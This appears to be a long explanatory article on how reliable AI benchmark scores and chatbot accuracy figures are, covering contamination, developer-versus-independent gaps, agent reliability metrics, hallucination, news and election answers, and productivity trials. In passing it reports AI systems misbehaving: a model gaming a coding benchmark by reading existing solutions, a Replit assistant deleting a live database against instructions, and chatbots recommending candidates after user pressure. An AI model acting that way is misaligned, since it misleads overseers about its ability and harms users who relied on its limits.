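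OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the benchmark's questions or answers in training. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

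A company may have commercial reasons to abandon a benchmark, such as a rival's lead on it. But OpenAI published examples of the faulty tests and the memorised answers, so programmers can check its argument for themselves.

A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder earned an impressive programming score by reading existing solutions in the projects' version history. The model attracted a lot of attention before people noticed how it got the score.

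Comparing an agent's scores on visible and hidden test cases shows how much it has adapted its work to the cases it can see. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, agents can check their work against some cases before facing others that they can't see. Thirteen of 14 models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the visible cases, and the other scored 35 points higher. But the ranking was nearly the same on both (a rank correlation of 0.96). Scores on visible cases may therefore exaggerate how good agents are while still ranking them fairly accurately.

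### How far developers' scores exceed independent ones

The broadest comparison is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a research fellowship programme in AI safety. It covers 194 cases in which a developer and an independent tester ran the same benchmark on the same model. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The difference in this gap between American and Chinese developers wasn't statistically significant.

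That average is only a rough guide. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and a language model did much of the matching. SPAR's *How We Built This*, which explains the method, gives 0.2 points as its example of a typical gap, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. The project's own audit also found 27 problems with its methods.

Epoch AI found a much smaller gap when it tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The published scores were higher for six of the eight models, but only by about 0.7 points on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One of the eight published scores came from an outside tester whose result the developer had endorsed. The standard error was two or three points for each model, so Epoch AI could have missed a small bias, but probably not one that averaged five points.

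Both findings could be right. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so a developer has few ways to raise the score through tools, scaffolds or marking. Agents' scores on long tasks depend much more on these choices, and o3's scores on FrontierMath show how large the gap can become.

Most scores have no independent result to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Of the 181 sets of results from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. A second tester therefore often gets a noticeably different result, though this doesn't show that the developers' scores were the higher ones.

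Readers often can't find out why a developer's score differs from an outsider's, because developers leave out the test settings. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported a score. They looked for basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details on average, and the developers supplied none.

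System cards should contain such details but don't always. Reuel and a colleague told Forlini that GPT-6 Astra's system card had "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't calculate how much of the change from 4.2% to 2% might have been due to chance.

### The gains that outsiders confirmed

These problems can explain a gap of several points, and sometimes a much larger one, but not most of the progress since 2024. Epoch AI measured o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In June 2026 it measured Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the main part and 88% on the hardest part. The corrections and the larger computing budget account for some of the rise, but not most of it.

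Contamination is also unlikely to explain the best result, which came from Fable 5, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. OpenAI had the answers, but without its written permission, Epoch AI couldn't give other companies the questions and answers that OpenAI owned. Anthropic could have seen questions when Epoch AI ran them through its model, but it wouldn't have received the solutions.

Programming ability has also held up on tests that models hadn't seen. The best American model scored 78% on CAISI's private programming test, only 3 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified. The developer of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had called it the strongest open model on standard programming tests. CAISI partly agreed, judging it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but well behind the leading American models.

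Developers sometimes publish results that make their own products look bad. OpenAI's SWE-bench study in February 2026 showed that its own GPT-5.2 had memorised answers. In 2025, OpenAI reported that o4-mini hallucinated on 48% of a set of questions about people, three times the rate of the older o1. Anthropic published its own assessment of the break-ins during security tests. These unflattering reports deserve more trust than a record score, although a developer can still choose which ones to publish.

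### Reading a reported score

Readers can learn a lot about a new record score by asking a few questions, and they should find most of the answers in the footnotes or the system card.

- Who ran the test? If only the developer did, an allowance of about five points is reasonable for an agent's score, and less for a multiple-choice test. An outside score is better evidence, provided the tester gave the model enough time and tools.
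- Can customers buy the model that earned the score? The name may be the same although the version, the scaffold or the amount of computing is different. The price per task is a useful clue, because a model that spends $100 on a problem may be no use to someone with a budget of $1.
- Did the rivals take the test under the same conditions? If not, the difference between the scores may come from the conditions.
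- How many questions were there? At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 6 points on 41 questions but less than 2 on 500. Small leads on short tests mean very little.
- Could the model have seen the answers? Private questions are safer than public ones, and questions that somebody wrote after the model's training are safer still. It also matters who paid for the benchmark and what they received.
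- Which tests are missing? If a developer reported a benchmark for its last model but not for the new one, the reader should look for an explanation or an outside result. OpenAI gave a detailed explanation for dropping SWE-bench Verified. A developer that drops a test without giving a reason may be hiding a poor score.

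## Independent tests of reliability

Most benchmark scores record one attempt at each question. A customer who plans to give an agent the same kind of job every day also needs to know how consistently it will succeed and how much damage it will do when it fails. Benchmark tables seldom cover either, and most of the evidence comes from universities, campaign groups and journalists. They have no model to sell, though some have their own reasons to find fault.

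### The parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton, separates an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right on average, from its reliability. The paper divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, using definitions taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to plan for failure.

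Consistency is the degree to which an agent does the same thing each time it gets the same task. Two agents can both be right 80% of the time but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, its users soon learn which tasks not to give it. If the other has an 80% chance on every task, its users have to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task, and average the scores. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

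Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. A tool may stop responding, a database may change its date format, or a customer may type "end my plan" where the tester had typed "cancel my subscription". The score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy.

Predictability is whether users can tell from an agent's stated confidence when it is likely to fail. This requires calibration, the match between the agent's confidence and how often it succeeds. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its users still can't tell which results to check. They also need what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, which means the agent reports higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

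Safety, in their narrow sense, means how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. They report it separately because an average would hide a rare disaster. In one of their examples, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An accuracy score would count that as one failure, the same as a misplaced comma.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

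If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing a 100-step job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, its chance is about 90%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore turns an agent that usually fails at jobs this long into one that usually succeeds.

A small test can't detect an improvement like that. If a system's failure rate is *p*, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

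*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The approximation is poor for very short tests, where the exact formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 45% after five successes in a row and 95% after a single success.

The trials also have to resemble the user's own work. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of easy questions wrong and 30% of hard ones. Someone whose questions are 95% easy will see an error rate of 3.4%, while someone whose questions are half hard will see 16%. Both figures are accurate, and a developer or a critic can get either one by choosing the questions.

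An error rate also doesn't measure how much the errors cost. If a shop's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month and gets 3% of them wrong, at $2 in staff time per mistake, the shop loses $600. If the chatbot gets only 0.1% wrong but each mistake promises someone a $500 refund, the shop loses $5,000. A person who checks the work before it takes effect can catch many such mistakes. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues think an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures could be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone.

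### Reliability compared with capability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest.

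Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

Accuracy rose a lot over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Agents usually coped with a broken tool, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

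Sceptics can easily overstate this result. The reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so a flat score doesn't mean that users see as many failures as they did in 2024. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and always fails the other half gets a perfect 1 for consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task gets 0.64, though most people would prefer it. The study found that agents' remaining failures are still hard to foresee, which matters most to companies that want to leave agents unattended.

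The result also suits Kapoor and Narayanan, who have argued since 2025 that AI will change the economy slowly. But they published their formulas, so others can repeat the work, and OpenAI and Google supplied some of the computing. The study has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. It used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

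### Easy questions, sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, a team at Google (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested many of those successors on questions that people find easy. The team wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and those in each group differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

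Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model is right on a single try, how often it is right at least once in sixteen tries at a group of four questions (four tries at each), and how often it is right on all sixteen.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in sixteen | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
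| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers had to be right. Some drop is expected, because sixteen tries give a model more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have answered only about 70% (0.978¹⁶) of the questions correctly all sixteen times. It did much better because it kept missing the same few questions. It answered 97.5% of the questions correctly four times out of four, almost the same as its 97.8% on one try.

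Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions on which its answers varied. A user can reduce the second kind of error by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't correct mistakes that the model always makes.

Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. In text-only groups, the nine best models got all sixteen right 83% to 97% of the time. At the low effort setting, which is faster and cheaper, GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen right in 74.3% of groups instead of 92.4%.

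The 85.8% comes from questions that Kelly and colleagues kept only if at least one model in their panel had failed them, so ordinary easy questions should produce fewer errors. It is also unclear whether people would do better. Four people with pen and paper tried one question from each group and were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. Even this slightly overstates human accuracy, because the researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four had solved. If a person's errors were independent, they would get all four questions in a group right only about 68% of the time on one try each, and the researchers did not test the volunteers over sixteen tries.

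Google has a stake in such a test, and it used its own Gemini models to make most of the images and to grade the answers. But OpenAI's models took the top two places, and when a rival's model reviewed the answers marked wrong, it flagged only about 3% as possibly right.

Models' answers on older tests also depend on how the questions are worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested up to 21 models on the same questions in several wordings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model solved 93.8% in the original wording, 97.8% in at least one wording and only 77.8% in all of them. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, the three figures were 70.6%, 87.2% and 46.1%. The median model got only 2.9% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, so most of these models must have been far behind the leaders. The original wording did not consistently help or hurt the models,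 so the published scores were a fair average but did not show how much the answers varied.

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

A model that miscounts coffee mugs does little harm if it admits that it isn't sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues, explains why models often don't admit uncertainty. The researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

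During the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that appear millions of times, so the model learns them almost perfectly. A private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the data once or never. When a user asks for that birthday, the most natural continuation is a date, so the model produces a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues prove that this kind of training leads to errors even if everything in the training data is true.

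Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this, usually by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are therefore rewarding confident guesses.

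Changing the marking would remove the incentive. Suppose a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model with probability *p* of being right expects to score

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to adopt rules like this and to state the penalty in the question. The proposal comes from a company whose models hallucinate, and it puts part of the blame on other people's tests. Readers can check the arithmetic without trusting OpenAI, though.

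Some critics go further and cite mathematical proofs that hallucination is inevitable, but the word has an unusual meaning in these proofs. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that has no notion of truth and counts a statement as a hallucination if it doesn't occur in the sources that the training data came from. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. Such a theorem can't show that chatbots must tell falsehoods. A chatbot could avoid telling any by declining every question it might get wrong, though it would be much less useful.

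Several things have improved since 2025. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so they depend less on what the model retained from training. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in the newest models they tested. The drop in hallucinations that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra also suggests improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself and published few details about it.

Models still make confident errors. In the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. These figures don't show that Anthropic's models are better calibrated, because the researchers didn't look for hedging in the right answers. A model that hedges about everything doesn't help its users.

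### Legal tools that promised no hallucinations

Lawyers have more reason than most people to worry about false statements that sound confident, because opposing lawyers will look up every case they cite. In 2023, companies that sell legal research software said they had dealt with the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports that Casetext advertised "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

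The companies relied on retrieval-augmented generation. When a lawyer asks a question, the software first searches a database of cases and statutes, then passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. This gives the model real cases to work from. The answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong case, or one that a higher court has overturned, or if the model misdescribes what the judge decided.

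Outsiders had trouble checking the claims because the products were closed. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford ran what they describe as the first preregistered test of such tools, publishing their plan before they began so that they couldn't change it to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

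The general-purpose model GPT-4 did worse, so looking up documents did reduce errors. But a lawyer who put ten questions to a tool with a 17% error rate would have had about a 16% chance of getting ten sound answers. At a 33% error rate, the chance would have been about 2%. If the researchers' questions were harder than a lawyer's usual ones, the real odds would have been better, but the tools would still have been far from "eliminating" the problem.

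LexisNexis's promise was the most carefully worded, since it covered only the citations. A tool can link to a genuine case and then misstate what the case says. Read narrowly, the promise may have been kept, but a lawyer who took it to mean that the answers were right would have been misled. LaCroix and colleagues call this pattern glosslighting. Grossman's apple seller example also applies, because a company that had measured its error rate and found it close to zero would have had a strong reason to publish the test.

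A later randomised trial, published in 2025, had more favourable results for this type of tool. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic legal work. Students who used Vincent AI, which also looks up legal documents, handed in about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without such a database handed in more. The two studies measured different things, because students can remove a tool's mistakes before handing in their work. The earlier range of 17% to 33% is not a reliable error rate for legal tools today, since the companies have changed the products and the models inside them.

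### Chatbots and the news

In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters, working in 14 languages, carried out the largest audit of AI answers about the news. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, which had done a smaller study that February, coordinated the work. They reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, which their toolkit defines as something that could materially mislead the user.

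The most common problem, found in 31% of the answers, was sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that never made it. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* also lists major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of the answers. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% had some kind of problem.

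Gemini accounted for a large share of these problems, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. That is still high, but the headline figure of 45% doesn't describe any of the four products well.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results because chatbots compete with them for readers. A missing credit also matters more to a news organisation than to somebody who wants to know who won an election, so a reader who cares only about facts should give more weight to the 20% figure. The broadcasters did report some progress since the February study, which they could have left out. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. The models have changed so much since mid-2025 that the old figures are a poor guide to today's products.

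Other tests give conflicting results about the trend. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the company NewsGuard found ten leading chatbots gave false information in reply to 35% of its news questions in August 2025, up from 18% the previous year. A chatbot that stops refusing difficult questions will give more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so it is hard to tell whether a rising rate of falsehoods reflects a decline in quality without also knowing the rates of refusals and correct answers.

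Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only because the graders objected to their balance or sources.

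None of these figures shows how people would do without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is unusual in addressing this. In its tests, chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge online information, said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

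### Chatbots and voting

Questions about how to vote are a hard test for language models because the rules differ between states and sometimes between counties, and they change from one election to the next. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that a voter who gets an answer for the wrong year or state can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in early 2024 about half of chatbots' answers to election questions were rated inaccurate by a majority of testers. One answer from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States.

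By June 2026 the results were better but uneven. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six free models 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded ones for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. They searched official sources for the correct answers, and seven analysts marked the replies to the ordinary questions after a language model had looked for possible errors.

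In English, 71% of these replies were accurate and complete. The rest were incomplete or unclear (16%), outdated (6%) or wrong (6%), and the researchers judged that 12% of all replies could seriously mislead a voter. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, 55% of replies were accurate and complete. On the loaded questions, which repeated false claims about past elections, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time in English.

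Accuracy varied widely between products. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete replies 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 questions per model, the standard error is about 4 points, so the order of those four is uncertain, but the gap between them and GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes or disputes, where models were most likely to fail, and asked each question only once.

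Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the weaker four, with 64%. Anthropic had published its own test of the model, which searched the web for 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. The company concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But the test measured whether the model searched, and it could find the right page and still leave out a deadline. A reader who saw only the 95% could easily mistake it for an accuracy score.

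### The October test and the companies' replies

The day before the midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported on NPR that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The report's figures come from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which had the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

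Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving earlier ones.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is fair in principle, and de la Fuente and colleagues warned of the same limit in their study. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's replies through the interface with those on the website and found them similar. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing Claude's error rate on the same questions in the product its customers use. Microsoft said it had improved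 Copilot's election answers.

NPR also ran a smaller test. A reporter posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, in some of which the reporter claimed to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters a list of candidates, but none gave one to the independent.

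OpenAI called this an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and said that it did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of Claude's American conversations. Both points are about how often the problem arises, but Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". A rule that fails when the user claims to be busy is unreliable even if few people have made that claim.

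### Two true figures from one test

An enthusiast and a sceptic can often take opposite headlines from the same study without either of them misquoting it.

| Test | The enthusiast's figure | The sceptic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Solved 98.8% of the groups at least once in sixteen tries | Solved 18.6% every time |
| EBU and BBC, news answers | 80% had no major error of accuracy | 81% had some problem |
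| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, election answers | 64% had no factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English voting answers | 6% were plainly wrong | 29% were wrong, outdated or incomplete |

The right measure of reliability depends on what the user can do about a failure. A programmer who can rerun a model until her automatic tests pass needs to know only the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision needs to know the chance that the agent is right every time. Someone who asks a chatbot when to register to vote will probably ask once and won't check, so the relevant figure is the share of answers that would make a voter miss the deadline.

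Sceptics and enthusiasts can also mislead by leaving out the date or the product. A sceptic who says in late 2026 that chatbots "get the news wrong 45% of the time" is citing a figure for four products from the summer of 2025 that includes missing credits as errors. An enthusiast who quotes GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% is citing the score of one of the best models on its highest setting, and a voter with a free chatbot may be using a much weaker model.

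## Trials and measurements at work

An employer who pays for an AI tool wants to know how much more work the staff will finish with it. Test scores don't measure this, because an agent may save time despite its mistakes, or be fairly accurate and still take more time to supervise than it saves. Researchers have therefore measured people at work with and without AI.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

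*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The average project had over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs their project needed, such as bug fixes, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

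The programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Before seeing the results, 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% on average, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each job would take matched the real times fairly well (a correlation of about 0.6). They also logged the times themselves, so they knew how long each job had taken. But they did each job only once, so they could only guess how long it would have taken the other way.

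Honest users can therefore report a benefit that isn't there, which is a reason to give little weight to the testimonials in a product announcement. Complaints have the same weakness, because a programmer who says AI wastes her time is also guessing how long the work would have taken without it.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found signs that AI helped least on the tasks the programmers knew best. They warned that the result might not apply to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

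Other early studies had found gains. In 2024 Paradis, Grey and colleagues, in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Google was testing its own tools on its own staff, and the researchers chose the task. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that estimated AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Experienced programmers accounted for all of the gain, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

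### Why METR had to change its experiment

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR's main concern was that the people and jobs missing from the data could have biased the results.

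Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One of them finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

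Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and saves nothing on the other six, so it saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the programmer keeps those four jobs out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

The same problem had affected the first trial to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back jobs that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant also predicted that citing the slowdown three months later would be a mistake.

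METR thinks programmers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence its first trial had shown to be unreliable, and calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Some programmers also refused paid work that they would have had to do without AI. These refusals are better evidence than the conversations because the programmers gave up pay, but some may have refused because working without AI had become unpleasant.

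Each of METR's options for a new design has a drawback. METR could run shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. If the researchers chose the tasks, programmers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks would be less like real work. METR could also assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none, which would make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI.

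### More code, and less of it reaching users

Other researchers have avoided the recruitment problem by studying records of ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. It shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

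The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The share that colleagues accepted fell from 91% to 85%. Output rose by a factor of 2.31 on the company's own measure, which counts only accepted changes and includes months when an engineer produced nothing.

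AI may not have caused all of this increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. For example, if a developer's output rose by a factor of 1.6 while those colleagues' rose by 1.1, AI's estimated effect would be 1.6/1.1, or about 1.45. The researchers' cautious estimate was 1.46. The rest of the increase came at about the same time for everyone, in early 2026, and could be due to better models, automated reviewers, or something unrelated to AI. The true effect in this company is therefore probably between about 1.5 and 2.1.

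The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests people weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller changes. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI helped little in large, mature projects.

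The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but there were so many more changes that reversals per developer still rose by a factor of about 1.4. Reversals also count only the mistakes that somebody notices, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues concluded that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

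The researchers regard their estimate as an upper limit for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no cap on spending, and its programmers had had months of practice with the tools.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both the code developers write and the software they publish. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers who had not adopted the same AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, however, developers using AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

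The choice of measure can make this gap look even larger. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases. An agent can write a thousand lines where a careful programmer would write a hundred, so line count is a poor measure of progress.

Demirer and colleagues think that people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and publish it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows what this implies. If *C* is the amount of coding, *H* is the amount of other human work and the two count equally, finished output *Y* is given by

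*Y*⁻³ = ½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³.

The exponent comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). If coding rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises by only about 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling until people do more of the other work or AI takes over some of it. The company in He and colleagues' paper took the second route when it handed reviewing to software.

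The 30% rise in releases may understate what users gained, since each release may contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so a better app may take users from a worse one without changing the total. Still, the 180% covers only the first stage of the work, so quoting it as a gain in productivity leaves out the later stages.

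### Freelance projects

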